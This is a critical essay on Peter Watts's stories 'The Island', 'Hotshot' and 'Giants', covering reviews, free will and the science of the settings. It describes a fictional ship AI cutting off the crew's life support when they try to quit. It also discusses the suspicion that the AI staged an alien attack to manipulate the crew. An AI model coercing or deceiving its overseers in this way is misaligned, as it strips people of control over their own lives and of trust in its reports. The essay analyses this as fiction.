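The reviewer in *The 2010 Hugo Awards* finds the ending typical of Watts because humans, AIs and aliens all turn out to behave badly. They still find the story too exciting to be depressing, because much of the pleasure is in discovering the alien along with Sunday. A StoryGraph reader, rotorguy64, is less impressed in *Beyond the Rift*, arguing that Watts had already linked intelligence with malevolence in *Blindsight* and that "The Island" adds little to the idea beyond a bleak twist. But rotorguy64 underrates the ending, which depends on Sunday's mistake as much as on the Island's malice. Dow, in *The New Space Opera 2*, calls "The Island" by far the strongest story in the anthology where it first appeared, and praises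 its grounding in the logic of natural selection.

Critics also differ on how far to side with Sunday. Wolfe, in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Peter Watts*, considers "The Island" Watts's best story and describes a classic conflict between a humane narrator and a mission program that sees no reason to save the Island. His description fits most of the plot but omits that Sunday threatens to kill her son and helps to destroy a stranger. John Klima, writing for Reactor, made the story his first choice for the Hugo. He notes that Sunday's narration biases readers against the AI while Dix makes them question her motives, and he thinks she and the Chimp are more alike than either would admit. Publishers Weekly's review of the 2013 collection *Beyond the Rift* counts the story among Watts's visions of "blindly expansionist colonialism". Sunday would probably agree, since she tells Dix that they are killing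 the Island to expand "some alien empire".

The most serious complaint is about the implied sex between Sunday and her son, Dix, after she learns of Kai's death. Foz Meadows, in Strange Horizons, calls it unnecessary and badly out of place in a story about morality, and points out that Sunday shows no attraction to Dix and constantly mocks his intelligence. *2010 Hugo nominee, novelette* (2010), a blog review that gives the story a B-minus, treats the relationship between mother and son as the real subject and finds the elaborate setting unnecessary for it. The last scene partly supports this view, because Sunday realises that Dix doesn't care about the Island and is inventing kinder explanations to comfort her.

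Even admirers concede that the story is difficult. *The Island by Peter Watts* (2010), a blog post that calls it "rigorous and bleak", reports a podcast in which Gary K. Wolfe and Jonathan Strahan, co-editor of the original anthology, agreed that people who don't read science fiction would struggle to follow it. The blogger partly agrees but would still give it to such readers.

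## "Hotshot" and "Giants": a crew made for the mission, and a crew member who sides with the AI

In "The Island", Sunday warns Dix that a machine cleverer than its makers is bound to develop its own agenda. She first heard the idea when she was seven, in an interview transcribed in "Hotshot", which is set before Eri's departure and was published in *Reach for Infinity* (2014). The interview follows a fight in which Sunday broke the nose and two ribs of another recruit, Kai, who will much later be Dix's father. She asks Dr Mamoro Sawada, of the crew psychology department, why the mission needs people when it could use machines that are just as smart or smarter. Sawada answers that nobody can predict even a person perfectly, and that something smarter than a person is "pretty much guaranteed to go off and do its own thing".

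Sunday objects that people can do that too. Sawada says people are more stable, because they have biological needs and instincts that go back millions of years. His answer partly fills a gap in the version she later gives Dix, because it gives a reason to expect a new kind of mind to have stranger aims as well as cleverer methods. Sunday takes him to mean that people are easier to control, because you can't starve a machine. Sawada talks over her, but she turns out to be right when the crew try to quit and the Chimp shuts off their life support.

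### How to make a volunteer

The United Nations Diaspora Authority (UNDA), which runs the mission, is building several ships, and Sunday is one of about fifty thousand recruits. UNDA groomed her parents as carefully as it groomed her, and it had plans for her thirty years before her conception. It cut back her social instincts so that she would miss only a handful of people, all of whom are going with her. It also sped up her childhood. At sixteen she has the development of a twenty-three-year-old, though she says this made the recruits faster and no smarter. (Letson dates the launch to the 23rd century, but the transcripts make Sunday sixteen in 2121, so the 22nd seems likelier.)

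Sunday's schooling starts when she is four. A tutor shows the children dying ecosystems and drowned coastlines, and explains that the gates are for whoever comes later, in case humanity destroys itself and has to rebuild. Sunday says it's too late for a project that would take thousands of years. The tutor replies that the recruits can see how everything turns out, and that the decision is theirs.

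UNDA repeats this offer for the next fourteen years. Sunday laughs at it once she is old enough to see the irony, and decides that the planners need her consent to keep blood off their hands. The offer is real in that nobody would stop her leaving, but the planners had already made her someone who wouldn't want to leave. At sixteen she tells Sawada that she would go mad doing anything else.

In his introduction to the anthology, Jonathan Strahan describes its stories as about striving and reaching for something more. "Hotshot" fits that theme awkwardly, because Sunday's longing for the stars is one of the traits UNDA built into her.

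### Sunday's argument about the tumour

Sunday cuts her wrists at sixteen. Sawada thinks she staged it, because she knew someone would reach her in time. She tells him about a prisoner whose uncontrollable sexual urges, including towards children, stopped when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The authorities released him because the tumour had made him do it. Sunday asks why the tumour should matter, since healthy people didn't choose how their brains are wired either and can't rewire them.

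Watts may have had a real patient in mind, a schoolteacher in Virginia whose case the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published in 2003. The teacher's sexual interest in children disappeared after surgeons removed a brain tumour and came back when the tumour regrew.

Sunday starts from the idea that the prisoner isn't to blame, because he didn't choose his tumour. But nobody chooses the brain they are born with, or most of what later happens to it. If lack of choice excuses the prisoner, it excuses everyone, and no one is responsible for anything. Sunday accepts this conclusion. When Sawada asks her why she cut herself, Sunday says that she doesn't do anything and neither does anybody else.

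The main reply among philosophers is compatibilism, which holds that a choice can be free even though it has causes. On this view, freedom depends on whether a person can weigh reasons and act on their own judgement. The Virginia patient knew that his behaviour was wrong but couldn't restrain himself, because the tumour had damaged his self-control. Most people have that self-control, whether or not they chose it, so he differs from a healthy person even if nobody edits their own synapses.

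Sunday's case is harder for compatibilism to settle, because her self-control is fine but her wish to go came from the people who want her to go. When Sawada asks why she keeps fighting them, she says it's because they made her the way she is. He answers that he has no more control over his desires than she does, except that blind chance shaped him and UNDA shaped her for a purpose. "Your purpose," she says. He replies that, in that case, the tumour must make a difference after all.

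Sawada has caught an inconsistency. If causes make everybody equally unfree, Sunday can't also say that she is less free than he is. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses a similar case, in which a goddess designs an embryo so that the man who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later. If every event has a cause and that man isn't free, it is hard to say why anyone else would be, since his life might feel exactly like theirs.

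But Sunday can have a grievance without being less free than Sawada. One reason to ask for consent is to protect people from others who might use them. Sawada was shaped by chance, whereas UNDA wants a particular answer from Sunday and designed her to give it. If she says yes, UNDA learns little except that the design worked. Her consent would mean more if she had another life she could imagine wanting, or if she could change her mind later, but UNDA has ruled out both.

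### The trip to the Sun

When UNDA asks for her final answer, Sunday says she needs a couple of months. She spends them on a trip with Industrial Enlightenment Inc., which sells "sundives". The company claims that earlier causes normally determine everything a brain does, but that a certain tangle of magnetic field near the Sun's surface can free it from those causes. Sunday wants to find out whether she is capable of quitting.

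Before she leaves, she visits Kai aboard Eri, in the only scene where the Chimp appears. When she asks where Kai is, it sends a map to her link and lights up a spot in the ship's underground forest. At this stage the Chimp is just a convenience, and she doesn't seem to mind that it has access to her head.

Kai thinks the trip is a waste. He says it might make her unpredictable for a while, but shuffling a deck of cards doesn't give the deck free will. He believes that everybody is only reacting, and he won't change his mind until somebody finds a neuron that fires without being stimulated.

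The tour company displays a glowing ball of brain cells that has no senses and no apparent input but is active anyway. The label calls it the only known example of free will. One tourist suspects that the staff start it up before visitors arrive, but they wouldn't need to. Real neurons in a laboratory dish often fire by themselves, because charged atoms leak through a cell's membrane until it discharges. No other cell pokes them, but their own chemistry still causes the firing, so Kai's test is too easy to pass. Another tourist asks what the ball is free to do, and the guide can only say that it's a proof of principle.

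The magnetic field is no more convincing as a source of freedom. At six thousand gauss, it is less than half as strong as the field in an ordinary hospital MRI scanner, which doesn't give patients free will. Watts partly anticipates this objection by having Sunday explain that the field's complexity matters as well as its strength.

For the dive, the company straps its customers down in case they hurt themselves or each other. The pilots sit in a cockpit shielded from the field, because nobody would trust them to fly the ship if they were free. UNDA put the Chimp at Eri's controls for much the same reason.

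The ship flies between two sunspots during a magnetic reconnection, when the field lines above them snap and rejoin. Other passengers sob or speak in tongues, but Sunday feels nothing. Then she notices that she can count 864 pores on the back of her hand, 106 of them sweating, which is beyond human eyesight. She realises that her brain is inferring the pores and showing her its conclusions as a picture. In the same way, she sees the universe begin with every possibility open and lose more of them at each instant. Her own future narrows towards a single point, eons away. She comes back delighted and ready to join the mission, saying that she has a destiny, which she considers better than freedom.

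Kai tells her that UNDA knew what she would do and wanted the trip to strengthen her commitment. She already knows this, and says it worked. By now she thinks the decision was never hers, but wasn't UNDA's either, because the planners are only clearing a path that already existed. This is too generous to them. If the early universe fixed her path, it did so partly through people who decided to breed a child for a job, and they are as responsible for that as anyone is for anything they do.

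The story also gives reason to doubt what she saw. During the dive, the scars on her wrists seem to vanish. When she shows Kai, he asks if she thinks he hasn't seen those before, which suggests that the scars are still there. She decides that he isn't ready, but her apparent mistake about the scars suggests that she could also be wrong about her destiny.

She also reads in the faces of Sawada and a colleague that astronomers have found aliens who enclose whole stars and are heading for Earth. The men's faces twitch, but neither confirms it. Sunday concludes that fear of a rival was all it took to make people build the ships, a much less noble motive than the one her tutor gave her.

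### Two ways to fix a motive

The planners gave the Chimp a goal it couldn't abandon, but they left the crew some freedom. Sawada explains after the fight with Kai that UNDA doesn't want "happy stupid robots", so it tolerates the wrong kind of initiative to get the right kind. But someone who can solve a problem nobody foresaw can also ask whether the mission is worth continuing, and in time some of Eri's crew decide that it isn't.

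UNDA therefore had to cultivate Sunday's loyalty for eighteen years, while the Chimp needed no persuading. But the Chimp may not have been so simple to make. Letson quotes a passage from the 2018 novella in which Sunday remembers it as a growing, playful mind until some mission priority stunted it. This is hard to reconcile with "The Island", where she says that the planners built it stupid and took nothing away. Letson thinks she is projecting her own situation onto the machine. That seems right, but it doesn't mean her memory is false, and someone whose own instincts had been trimmed would have good reason to notice the same thing being done to another mind.

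### A ship inside a planet inside a star

"Giants" takes place long after the revolt, and its narrator is a crew member who opposed it. Eri has to pass through a red giant star, and hides inside Thule, an ice giant planet that is falling into the star. While he was still writing the story, Watts posted an excerpt on his website under the title *Turducken* (2012), the name for a chicken inside a duck inside a turkey.

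The Chimp chose the system for a build because it looked perfect from a distance. By the time its scouting machines reported otherwise, the ship was already committed. Something huge had passed through a few hundred thousand years earlier and scattered more than a dozen planets out of their orbits. The star's brightness also varies irregularly. The crew have abandoned the build and only want to get out.

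The plan is to use Eri's gravity drive to lower the ship into Thule's atmosphere, down to a layer that still holds some of the cold of deep space. Thule then plunges through the star, which boils its atmosphere away from the top. Eri has to stay below the scorching part and above the crushing pressures near the core, in a gap that the narrator says is always shrinking. One commenter on the excerpt asked whether the pressure near the core would stay that high for long. With less atmosphere overhead, the pressure at any given depth should fall, so Eri might be able to sink as the atmosphere boiled away.

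A red giant is a much easier star to fly through than the Sun. If it has the Sun's mass and twenty times its width, which is on the small side for a red giant, its average density is about a seventh that of air at sea level. Its outer layers are thinner still, because much of the mass is in the core. A planet falling in from far away would reach the surface at around 140 kilometres a second, so a trip across the full width would take

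28 million km ÷ 140 km/s ≈ 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

The narrator expects "a hell of a long weekend", which is about right.

The ship's speed is more of a problem, as a reader with the username Nix pointed out under *Turducken*. At a fifth of the speed of light, Eri would pass through a planet the size of Neptune in less than a second. To shelter inside Thule, it must have slowed to roughly Thule's speed. Nix also asked why it would need a gravity assist, a close pass that uses another body's motion to speed a ship up. The most it could gain from a planet moving at 140 km a second is 280 km a second, less than half a per cent of its usual speed. That might be useful if the ship had slowed to a small fraction of its usual speed, but its own drive would still have to provide most of the acceleration.

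During the passage, something attacks the ship. *elusivity's review*, a reader's review on StoryGraph, describes a seemingly sentient force that strips away the ship's "eyes" and hammers at its door. Athens, in *Clarkesworld #96, September 2014*, a review for Tangent Online, also calls it an alien attack. Tachyon Publications lists life inside stars among the ideas in the 2026 collection, which could refer to these attackers or to another story in the book, about something colonising the Sun.

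### The Chimp's hand-puppet

The narrator, whom elusivity names as Viktor Heinwald, still has his link to the Chimp. His companion, Hakim, is one of the crew who burned theirs out. Hakim wakes up knowing nothing about the danger, and Viktor resents having to explain it with words and diagrams while time runs short. He thinks the rebels blinded themselves out of pique.

Hakim asks Viktor three times what they are doing there. Viktor first explains why the ship has come to this system, then says that the Chimp wakes people whenever it meets too many unexpected variables, and that this is all they are for. When Hakim finally gets him to discuss why the Chimp woke these two in particular, Viktor says it was just their turn. Hakim suggests that the Chimp wanted its "hand-puppet" there to keep an eye on things. Viktor then asks whether it would be so unreasonable for the Chimp to want someone on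 deck who won't try to pull the plug. Within a few lines he goes from denying the arrangement to defending it, so he isn't a neutral witness.

Viktor has some cause for complaint too. Hakim slept through the revolt and knows about it only from others' accounts, which have turned Viktor into a bogeyman over a few million years. Athens says every human aboard hates him. In Sunday's stories the main injustice is the Chimp's hold over the crew, but here the crew have also been cruel to one of their own.

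The Chimp looks more reasonable from Viktor's point of view. It misjudged the system from far away, as a human astronomer might have, then recognised that the situation had become too complicated and followed its rule to ask for help. Viktor doubts that Hakim can find a better route than the Chimp, though Hakim is good with numbers and will certainly try. So waking people doesn't guarantee they'll have anything to add. Viktor also calls the Chimp "he", while the young Sunday of "Hotshot" says "it".

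The two men still need each other. Athens reads the story as being about adversaries who must set aside their enmity to survive. Hakim depends on Viktor for information from the Chimp, the Chimp depends on people when it runs out of methods of its own, and all of them depend on the ship holding together.

According to elusivity, Hakim wonders whether the AI engineered the danger so that it could use Viktor to win back the crew's trust. UNDA had used a similar trick earlier, when it let Sunday dive into the Sun because the experience would bind her to the mission. She came back convinced that humans unite only when they have an enemy.

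The Chimp probably wouldn't put the ship through a star just to make friends. In "The Island", it refuses to turn by a few millionths of a radian because of the added risk. But it could fake an attack by sending Viktor false readings and making some noise at the hull, and Hakim has no link to check with. Losing the outside sensors would help the Chimp hide the deception, but it is also what would happen if something really were tearing them off. Like Sunday's suspicion about the drones, Hakim's theory is almost impossible to disprove.

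Critics liked the story but said little about this question. Athens praises the science and thinks "Giants" stands well on its own, although it is a sequel to "The Island". The blog post *Peter Watts Giants* calls it entertaining and thought-provoking, and says it repeatedly surprised the reviewer. elusivity gives it four stars and discusses the link the most. Viktor believes that the link adds to a human's knowledge and ability and takes nothing away, while the others fear that the machine absorbs anyone who uses it.

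Viktor is decent evidence for his own side. He is sarcastic, he notices what Hakim is really asking, and he can imagine how he looks to people who hate him. Dix also had a working link and could do none of this, so Dix's limitations probably came from his upbringing rather than from the link. But if the link had changed what Viktor wanted, he would have trouble noticing, because his loyalty would feel like common sense to him. Sunday had the same difficulty at eighteen, when she tried to work out whether she wanted to go to the stars by relying on a wish that UNDA had given her.
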